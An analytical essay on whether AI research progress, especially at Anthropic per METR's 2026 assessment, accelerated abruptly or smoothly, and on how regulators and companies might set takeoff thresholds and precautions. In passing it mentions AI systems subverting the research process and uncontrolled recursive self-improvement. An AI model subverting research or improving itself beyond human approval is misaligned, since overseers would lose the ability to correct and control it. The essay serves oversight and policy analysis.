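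The shape of the capability trend wouldn't show whether takeoffs fall into two groups. A threshold in self-improvement might not be visible in the trend either, because r can pass through 1 without any sudden change in the rate of progress.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predicted AI progress. A flexible curve can fit past data closely just by following chance variation, so Epoch fitted each of the eight to the earlier part of a series and checked its predictions for the following months. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the check. Epoch chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

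The slowest candidate was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. A third was a line that could bend once, at a date the computer selected, if the bend improved the fit enough. The other five were smooth curves that accelerate, and the most extreme reaches infinity at a finite date.

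Epoch applied the curves to four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, a single straight line fitted to data from 2023 onward did clearly worse than curves that speed up. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, so the best fit has both a jump and a kink.

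Frequent launches can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between record-setting models with a straight line. The main conclusions held in all four. Epoch also dropped individual observations or short stretches of data to see whether a different curve would perform best. Several of the smooth curves performed almost equally well on each measure, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

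This is good evidence that progress accelerated, but weaker evidence for a break. By April 2026 it was well known that reasoning models had done well, so the choice to fit them a separate trend line benefited from hindsight. Testing on later data doesn't remove that advantage, because Epoch had seen that data too. The candidate that estimated a break date from the data, without information about which were reasoning models, did not perform best.

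The two lines also sort AIs by type rather than date, so on this account a non-reasoning model released today would fall on the slower line. That makes the split the closest thing in the capability data to a psychiatric category, though the cases are AI models rather than takeoffs. The category is blurry because the data can't separate three changes that Epoch notes happened over the same few months: companies let models use more computing power when answering, made heavier use of reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success), and began to produce models that write out their reasoning.

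WeirdML was the only measure that showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not trained for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest break. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The speed-up may therefore be real but largely limited to tasks of that kind.

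### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much better access for its study of a later acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had staff inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, equivalent to about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

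The headline measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models the company had not released. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. After considering evidence besides AECI, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had sped up about twofold, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

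The range from 1.1 to 2.9 matters more than the confidence interval because it shows how much the result depends on choices such as which models to include and where to divide the series. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. At the low end of the range, there is hardly any acceleration.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. On the simplest reading, if AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by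 itself.

Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so some of it would not have been decisive.

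METR's incentives look reasonably good. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague review that person's work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they talked themselves into the result.

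Anthropic's incentives are harder to judge. It was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was at work, and it decided what the public could see. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR had access to the hidden evidence and still supports the conclusion, which should count as some evidence for it. But outsiders have only METR's word about that evidence, so they have to rely mostly on the published AECI scores.

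### One doubling each

In the most interesting challenge, nostalgebraist (2024) accepts METR's measurement but disputes what caused the change. Writing in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, nostalgebraist argued that the industry had already been through a very similar event. The highest ECI score held by any company began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. When nostalgebraist looked at each company separately, the change was mostly in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled and then stayed about constant.

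So each company's pace of progress doubled once, at different times. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the one from reasoning models, the leading edge of the industry should now be moving four times as fast as it did originally, and it isn't. nostalgebraist suggests that the Anthropic break may just be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving a year late. AI coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with that year's acceleration, so a company can evidently double its pace without them.

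METR's figures give this some support. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration since October 2025 was only 1.4-fold. If the industry's pace doubled in September 2024, about six months into METR's baseline period, the average pace during that period would have been about 1.7 times the original. A second doubling would then have produced a further acceleration of about 2.4-fold, while no further change in pace would have produced a figure of about 1.2-fold. METR's 1.4 is much nearer to 1.2. This rough calculation assumes that METR used the same two periods for all developers.

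METR offers two other explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also says its estimate could be too high if the historical rate was unusually slow, which is close to nostalgebraist's point. If Anthropic missed the 2024 acceleration, its old pace is a low baseline for comparison.

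The catching-up story has two difficulties. First, Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break, so the story requires the large-scale version of the training to have come some time after the first product. Second, METR's claim about AI concerns what sustains the faster pace now. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the pace may have picked up for a mixture of reasons, but that AI is probably the main reason it has stayed high. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the hidden evidence. On that account, nostalgebraist could be right about how the acceleration began and METR about why it continued, even though the chart shows a single straight line.

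The trend in the world's best score can also break when no company changes pace. Suppose one company starts 10 points ahead and improves by 15 points a year, while its rival improves by 25. The rival takes the lead after a year, and the best score then rises by 25 points a year instead of 15.

A trend that shows a sharp break when an observer follows only the leading company can look like a smooth acceleration when all the companies are added together. Todd shows this with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

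### A bigger model or a faster pace

Anthropic also introduced a new tier of models during the period METR studied. Claude Mythos was larger than the Opus models, previously Anthropic's largest, and scored much higher. Comparing Mythos with earlier Opus models mixes the benefit of greater size with the pace of improvement.

A jump in the middle of a period can look like a faster trend. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, apart from a single jump of 10 points halfway through the second year. If models appear evenly over that year, the best-fit straight line through their scores has a slope of 30 points a year. An analyst would report that the pace had doubled, although it was 15 points a year both before and after the jump.

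Mowshowitz was always sceptical that a one-off jump explained the recent rise, but allows that someone looking only at the public models could argue for a step up at Mythos and no other change. If that were right, the models after Mythos should have returned to the old rate of improvement. But the unreleased models kept improving quickly, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

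The forum user dprkay (2026) tried to combine the two explanations in *dprkay's Shortform* by having Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's published chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos without a change in slope did not fit. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Delaying the change in slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raised the figure to 1.69. So a new tier may explain part of the 1.9-fold rise, but a sizeable acceleration remains.

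It is odd that a larger model would produce a jump when METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute. dprkay suggests that Mythos was on the existing compute trend and that Opus 4.7 and 4.8, released around the same time, were well below it. METR might also have meant only that compute didn't explain the change in slope, in which case it could still explain a jump.

Looking only at the Opus models should avoid the problem of size, but their recent pace can't last long without them overtaking the larger models. Their scores recently rose by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. dprkay guesses that Anthropic has been using Mythos to help train Opus, which would let the smaller models catch up for a while. If so, the steep Opus line results from the Mythos jump and isn't separate evidence of a faster pace.

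dprkay ends up thinking that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. Several straight lines, each somewhat steeper than the last, would amount to a curve. There might be a real kink every time a new model enters use inside the company, but with many small kinks there is little reason to single one out as the start of something new.

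### How much help AI would have to give

Cotra worked out what METR's conclusion implies for research inside Anthropic. Capability depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't sped up, researchers' work has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raised the figure to about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff estimate their own speed-up at around twelvefold.

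The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because people judge their own productivity poorly and the calculation could easily have given five or twenty. Thomas Kwa gives a more cautious estimate in a note for METR. Starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is compatible with the tenfold figure but far from demonstrating it.

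The reason for the last step in Cotra's calculation also affects the shape of the trend. In Jones's equation, a one-off boost to research steepens the trend only temporarily. If the efficiency of algorithms triples every year, β is 0.6, and a tool doubles research output overnight, the pace of progress doubles at first. But ideas then get harder to find more quickly, and the pace falls to 1.35 times the old one after a year and 1.15 times after two. To keep the pace doubled, the boost has to keep growing. A trend that stays straight and steep for several years would therefore suggest that its cause is still getting stronger, as AI assistance would be, or that ideas are not getting harder to find as fast as economists assume.

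Neither possibility means that the acceleration has become self-sustaining. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's findings. Davidson updated strongly on the claim that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderately on the claim that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power.

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The first link looks much stronger than Davidson had believed. For the second, a twofold acceleration without faster growth in compute rules out the most severe bottlenecks, such as the near-zero substitution in one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. A bottleneck could still take effect a little later, which Davidson always found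 more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips would never find them.

Davidson points out that people who doubt AI caused the acceleration must still accept that an ordinary increase in research effort brought more progress than expected, which strengthens the third link. This seems right, but the link would weaken again if the extra progress came from one productive new method, such as reinforcement learning on reasoning, and researchers used up its benefits.

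### Half a point

Even if everyone agreed on the causes, they could not tell from the published scores whether Anthropic's progress has a kink. dprkay gives the recent AECI trend as about 29 points a year, so a 1.9-fold acceleration implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. The invented example at the start of this section used nearly the same numbers.

Put the kink at t = 0, and watch the index for one year on each side. Measured from its value at the kink, the index is 15t before and 30t after, which is the same as

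22.5t + 7.5|t|

A quadratic can match the first term perfectly, so only the |t| matters. The best fit to |t| between −1 and 1, by least squares, is 3/16 + (15/16)t². The kinked line therefore differs from the best-fitting curve by

7.5 × (|t| − 3/16 − (15/16)t²)

The kinked line differs most from the curve at the kink, where it is 1.4 points lower. It is 0.9 points lower at both ends, and about halfway between the kink and each end it rises to at most 0.6 points above the curve. The typical difference (root mean square) is 0.5 points.

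Scores for actual models vary by more than the largest gap between the kink and the curve. On METR's chart, two unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same underlying models. Their scores differ from those of their public counterparts by 1.6 to 1.7 points. Separate models, with different sizes and training, presumably vary even more.

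More models would help, but only slowly. If scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so that two models typically differ by about 1.7, an analyst needs about 20 models over the two years before the difference between the shapes reaches twice its standard error. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the analyst needs about 55. The errors must also be independent, which they aren't if one company's models share training data or if a particular benchmark happens to suit all of them.

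A 1.9-fold change in slope doesn't favour the kink either, because fitting one straight line to each year of the smooth curve in the example gives slopes of 15.5 and 29.5, a ratio of 1.9. METR's estimate measures how much progress has accelerated but not how suddenly the acceleration happened.

A jump is easier to detect than a kink. The 10-point jump halfway through a year differs from its best-fitting straight line by up to 5 points, and typically by 2.5, about five times the typical difference between the kink and the curve. This is why the unreleased models could be evidence against a pure Mythos jump but can't settle whether the rest of the acceleration was abrupt.

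The index may also bias the shape of the trend. dprkay suspects that ECI-type scores tend to form straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to the latest models and companies train models in response to the benchmarks. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, so the scatter is more likely to grow than to shrink.

### Counting discoveries

One way to avoid the problems of benchmarks is to count the discoveries AI helps people make. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery.

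Such records have three advantages. They count discoveries, so zero and "twice as many" have their ordinary meanings and nobody has to defend an artificial unit. They also go back to before language models existed, which gives a longer baseline than any AI benchmark can. And nobody designed the problems around current AIs.

But the number of discoveries can surge for reasons mostly unrelated to the pace of AI progress. Suppose a new model is the first that can find a certain kind of software flaw, 1,000 such flaws exist, and its users find half of the remaining ones each month. They find 500 in the first month, 250 in the second and 125 in the third. The rate of discovery jumps and then falls, although AI improved only once. The count would also rise if more people searched, or if AI made it easier to write up and report minor findings.

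Public contests avoid some of this because the goal stays fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. In an April note, METR sorted the improvements by whether people or AI agents had contributed them. Such a record shows who made each improvement and when, so it can help identify the cause of an acceleration as well as its size. However, the speedrun covers one small model, and the room for improvement shrinks as the best time falls.

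### What would favour a break

Later data will be the most useful evidence. In the invented example, the predictions from the kink and the curve are 6 points apart six months after the data end and nearly 15 points apart after a year. For Anthropic, a kink in October 2025 predicts that AECI will rise by about 29 points in the year to October 2027, as it did the year before, while the best-fitting curve predicts a rise of about 42.

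That comparison may not distinguish a kink from a curve. METR's confidence interval for the new pace runs from about 23 to 43 points a year, so a kink with a steeper slope than METR's best estimate could produce nearly the same result as a curve. The curve's forecast is also uncertain. With ten models and a scatter of 2 points, its standard error is about 4 points just six months ahead. A better test would be whether the pace is higher in 2027 than in 2026. If it is about the same, that favours a break in late 2025. If it has risen again, especially if it rises a little with each new model, a curve is the better description.

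Companies could also look more closely at the suspected date of the break, because the two shapes differ most at the kink. They have many unreleased intermediate versions of their models from that time, and testing a few dozen on the same benchmarks would cost little compared with training a new model. The versions should come from one tier, with similar amounts of training compute, so that a change in size isn't mistaken for a change in the pace of progress.

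A real break in the trend should appear on the same date in otherwise unrelated measures. If Anthropic's scores on programming tests, its progress on tasks that need judgment and the efficiency of its algorithms all changed slope in the same month, a flaw in one index could not explain it. Epoch's WeirdML result is slight evidence against such a broad break in 2024, though the data were thin.

Comparing companies would help identify the cause. If each company's pace changes when it scales up reinforcement learning, that would support nostalgebraist's explanation. If the pace changes a few months after the company's researchers start using a model of a certain ability, whatever the training method, that would suggest that AI's own contribution caused the change, and perhaps that this contribution becomes large at a certain level of ability. Two companies are too few to tell, but Google, Meta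 and the Chinese laboratories will provide more cases if they publish enough dates.

The way to interpret a jump is to see whether later models fill the gap. dprkay notes that Opus 5.5, from the smaller tier, is already close to the Mythos line. If companies can build models at every level between the old Opus series and Mythos, the jump reflects which sizes Anthropic decided to train. If the gap stayed empty after several companies had tried to fill it, that would be much stronger evidence that progress at that point has to come all at once.

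## Setting a cutoff on a continuum

Governments and AI companies may have to decide what rate of AI improvement is too fast before anyone knows whether fast takeoff has a natural boundary. If it has none, they will need to choose a cutoff, as doctors do for high blood pressure.

### Where high blood pressure begins

In middle age, the risk of dying from a stroke or heart disease roughly doubles with every 20-point rise in systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), starting from about 115. There is no reading at which the harm begins, so doctors decide when to start treatment by weighing its benefits against its harms.

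The cutoff can still be fairly exact. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of strokes but gives one patient in 200 a side effect as bad as a stroke. The benefit outweighs the harm for anyone whose risk of a stroke is above 2 percent. If the risk is 1 percent at a blood pressure of 120 and doubles every 20 points, doctors should start treatment at 140. If chemists then halve the side effects, the cutoff drops to 120, although nothing about blood pressure has changed. A high price for the drug would raise the cutoff.

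Real guidelines are set in a similar way, but with more argument. In 2015 an American trial called SPRINT compared two blood pressure targets in more than 9,000 adults at high risk of heart disease. Patients treated to a systolic target below 120 rather than 140 had about a quarter fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events, but more of them fainted or had kidney problems. Two years later, American cardiologists lowered the definition of high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. The change raised the share of American adults counted as having the condition from about 32 to 46 percent. European cardiologists knew about the trial but kept the cutoff at 140/90.

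Kendell and Jablensky call a diagnosis useful if it gives substantial information about a patient's prognosis or likely response to treatment, and high blood pressure easily qualifies. They also accept that different definitions of the same condition can be useful for different purposes. A narrow definition of schizophrenia is better for predicting how patients will fare, while a broader one is better for studying inheritance. A practical kind can therefore have more than one boundary, depending on who is using it.

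### How far AI gets during a response

For takeoff, the equivalent of the drug is whatever an institution can do about it, and the most important property of that response is how long it takes. Bostrom's bands rest on this idea, but no published work appears to turn it into a formula. If capability doubles every D months and a response takes T months, capability grows during the response by a factor of

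2^(T/D)

The table gives this factor for three imaginary institutions: a company that can change its plans in two months, a regulator that needs six, and a legislature that needs two years.

| Capability doubles every | Company (2 months) | Regulator (6 months) | Legislature (2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 months | 1.6 | 4 | 256 |
| 1 month | 4 | 64 | 17 million |

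There is no break in any column. For the regulator, going from a doubling time of 3.1 months to one of 2.9 raises the growth only from 3.8-fold to 4.2-fold. But if an institution knows the most growth it can tolerate, M, it can calculate the doubling time at which a takeoff becomes too fast for it:

D = T / log₂ M

An institution that can tolerate fourfold growth in capability before it responds should set its cutoff for a fast takeoff at a doubling time of half its response time. That is one month for the company, three months for the regulator and a year for the legislature. A takeoff in which capability doubles every six months is therefore slow for the company and the regulator but fast for the legislature.

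The choice of M is a judgement about safety. Fourfold growth might be tolerable if precautions tested on one AI still work on an AI four times as capable, and far too much if they don't. The formula also needs a measure that can double. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can't, but an institution could set a limit in points instead. dprkay reads Anthropic's version of the index as showing two rates of progress, about 15 and 29 points a year. At those rates, Anthropic's AI would gain about 7.5 or 14.5 points during a six-month response. A regulator that could tolerate a gain of 10 points in that time would set its cutoff at 20 points a year, between the two rates.

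The formula is too optimistic if progress speeds up during the response. Suppose the first doubling takes three months and each later one is 20 percent shorter. Capability then grows about fivefold in six months instead of fourfold. The response time should also include the time it takes to notice that anything has happened, which can be long.

Each institution has its own line, which moves when the institution changes. If the regulator learns to respond in three months, its line moves from a doubling time of three months to one of six weeks, and some takeoffs that were too fast no longer are. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) doubt that institutions will speed up along with AI. They warn that rapid progress could push officials into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. But they also think it could attract political attention,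 and that AI forecasting tools might help people adapt. I expect companies to shorten their response times much sooner than legislatures, which would move their lines further apart.

### Anthropic's factor of 2

Anthropic has already adopted such a cutoff in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it plans to take as its AI becomes more capable. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research.

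Nothing special happens to AI at a factor of 2. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's explanation that the doubling is a "potential early warning". The danger is much further along, when automated research compounds and produces the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billion-fold increase in scale within a year. Anthropic plans to finish several precautions by the time its models reach the threshold, including ambitious research on security, central logs of all critical AI development that AI can search for threats, and better tests of whether its models are aligned.

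The value of this cutoff therefore depends on whether it leaves enough time to finish the precautions. Doubling the pace of progress squares the factor by which capability grows during any response. If capability used to double once a year and now doubles every six months, it grows twofold instead of 1.4-fold during a six-month project, and 16-fold instead of fourfold during a two-year project. A cutoff at a factor of 2 could leave ample time for the shorter project but too little for the longer one.

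### A near miss

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered its models up to 15 July, concluded that the company had not reached the threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a figure above 2 plausible.

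The public report contained a hint of this. The technology news site SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as saying that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, but readers could not tell from that how close the estimate was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. From numbers in the private version, METR worked out a 1.97-fold acceleration on one of the company's leading indicators. In METR's view, readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

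These two conclusions are compatible because the danger doesn't start at the cutoff. On a continuum, a 1.97-fold speedup is almost the same as a twofold one. If capability used to double once a year, it would grow 1.98-fold in six months at the first pace and twofold at the second. That difference is too small to make any precaution unnecessary at one pace and urgent at the other.

The uncertainty in the estimate is also much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2.03. METR's later 1.9-fold estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the leading indicator was about as uncertain, and its errors were symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 1.97 would mean a 46 percent chance that the true figure is above 2, and an estimate of 2.03 would mean a 54 percent chance. That difference is very little evidence for treating the first as a pass and the second as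 a failure.

The near miss matters more for timing. METR published its review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the risk report covered. If capability was doubling every six months, it grew about another 50 percent before the public learned that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. A regulator who waited for the review before starting a six-month response would have finished almost ten months after the date the report covered.

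### Disputes at the edge

The argument over whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold continued through the autumn. The company said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's October assessment and concluded that Anthropic already had. Mowshowitz lists estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from two of the company's recent model reports, followed by METR's 1.9. All are below the 1.97 that METR had derived from the older figures, so the differences between methods are larger than the distance to the threshold.

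The definition leaves room for more disagreement. The baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, so the doubts about whether Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025 apply here too. Readers could also disagree about how much of the doubling AI has to cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raises the rate from 1 to about 1.7. That falls short if AI has to cause the whole doubling. If the total has to double and AI only has to be the main reason, 1.9 could be close enough.

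Such details matter more near the cutoff. The choice of baseline matters far more to a company at 1.97 than to one at 1.2. Honest mistakes also matter more there. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, partly because the sample was so small.

The burden of proof can move the line much further than any of this. With the uncertainty assumed above, Anthropic could be 95 percent confident of being below 2 only if its estimate was under about 1.5, and of being above 2 only if its estimate was over about 2.6. A rule that requires precautions unless the company can show it is below the line therefore takes effect at about 1.5, and one that requires them only once the company is shown to be above it takes effect at about 2.6. METR's interval covers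 only errors in the models' scores, so the real gap is probably wider. Anyone who writes a threshold for an uncertain quantity should say which rule applies. For an early warning, the cautious rule makes more sense, because taking precautions somewhat early usually does less harm than taking them too late.

### Steps instead of a cliff

Doctors reduce how much the exact cutoff matters by matching the treatment to the risk. When American cardiologists lowered the cutoff for high blood pressure, most of the people newly classified as having it got advice about diet and exercise. The share of adults for whom the guideline recommended drugs rose by only about two percentage points.

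A graded rule for AI companies could work the same way. Suppose a company had to devote a share of its computing power to safety equal to 20 percent times the amount by which its acceleration exceeded 1. The share would be 19.4 percent at 1.97 and 20.6 percent at 2.03, a difference too small for anyone to fight over very hard. A compromise would be to set several thresholds, perhaps with an outside audit at 1.5, strict security at 2 and a halt to training larger models at 3. The harm from mistakes could be weighed separately for each threshold, since an unnecessary audit does much less damage than an unnecessary halt.

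Early steps would also keep people watching the middle of the range. METR criticised the February report's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it. A single cutoff at full automation would not cover that period.

Some decisions, however, are all-or-nothing. A company either publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or keeps them private, and it can't take them back once they're published. Having several thresholds also means more cutoffs to argue about, though less depends on each.

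The simplest alternative is to report the acceleration itself, with its uncertainty, and let each institution set its own cutoff. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and with what effects, such as how researchers spend their time, how spending divides between staff and equipment, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. They expect no single measure to be reliable, so they want people to read them together. They suggest reporting commercially sensitive figures confidentially to auditors or governments.

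"About 1.97, and possibly above 2" would have been a better public statement than "not yet by a factor of 2". But publishing a number doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A company could report 1.5, then 2, then 3, and explain each time why it saw no need to change course.

### The case for a bright line

This is why a fixed line can be worth having even though everyone knows it is arbitrary. Driving at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 29, but with a speed limit of 30, drivers know how fast they may go and a police officer with a radar gun can check whether they broke the limit. People can also agree on a line before they know who will cross it, which helps because once a company has an expensive new model ready, its staff will easily think of reasons to make an exception for it.

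Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way around it. He also thinks companies would act on a model that was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He still wants them to honour thresholds as written, even when a case seems as if it shouldn't count, because a commitment is supposed to hold in exactly those cases. He would allow changes based on good evidence, but would set a much higher bar for them when a decision is pending.

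When risk categories have no defined cutoff, an outsider can't show that a label is wrong. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also retroactively reclassified February's risk as "low", and says he knows of no strict definition of either term.

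Anthropic's threshold is precise, at twice an earlier rate of AI progress, but outsiders can't easily check it, so it lacks the main advantage of a bright line. A limit on the computing power used to train a model, like the one in the European Union's AI Act, is much easier to check, but it would miss an acceleration that came from better algorithms. A threshold based on something companies can count might work better, such as the number of weeks between one generation of models and the next, or the share of training decisions that no person reviewed. Companies could manipulate these measures too, so regulators would probably need more than one.

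A sensible arrangement would combine graded precautions with a few fixed thresholds. Companies would report the acceleration regularly, and the precautions would increase with it. The thresholds would govern irreversible steps. They should be set well below the level that worries people, so that there is still time to argue over whether a company is at 1.97 or 2.03.

### Banning recursive self-improvement

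A criminal ban needs a definite boundary, because a court has to convict or acquit. Some politicians want to ban recursive self-improvement. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) asks what would count as AI-driven self-improvement under rules for AI companies.

If the term covers any contribution by AI to research on improving AI, a ban would criminalize programmers who use a coding assistant at an AI company. Under a narrower definition, limited to feedback strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, a prosecutor would have to prove that a company had crossed a threshold when there was almost no visible sign of it at the time.

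Two other definitions lead to opposite conclusions about Anthropic. SiliconANGLE describes recursive self-improvement as a future in which AI models can improve themselves autonomously. Brinsa's account of METR's findings suggests that this had not happened by October, since AI was mainly helping people do research and staff described only early signs of more autonomous work. A law against autonomous self-improvement would probably not have applied to the company, but a law against using AI to double the pace of progress might have.

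The version based on autonomy is easier to evade than the one based on pace, because a company could employ someone to approve whatever the AI proposed. But the version based on pace would bring every argument about baselines and causes into court. Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by banning specific acts, such as letting an AI start a large training run without a named person's approval, and by requiring that person to understand what they approved. They would also need to cover AI that companies use only internally. Anthropic said in August that it did not plan to release Model 2, which Axios describes as apparently more powerful than the company's best public model, so a law that applied only to released products would not have covered it.
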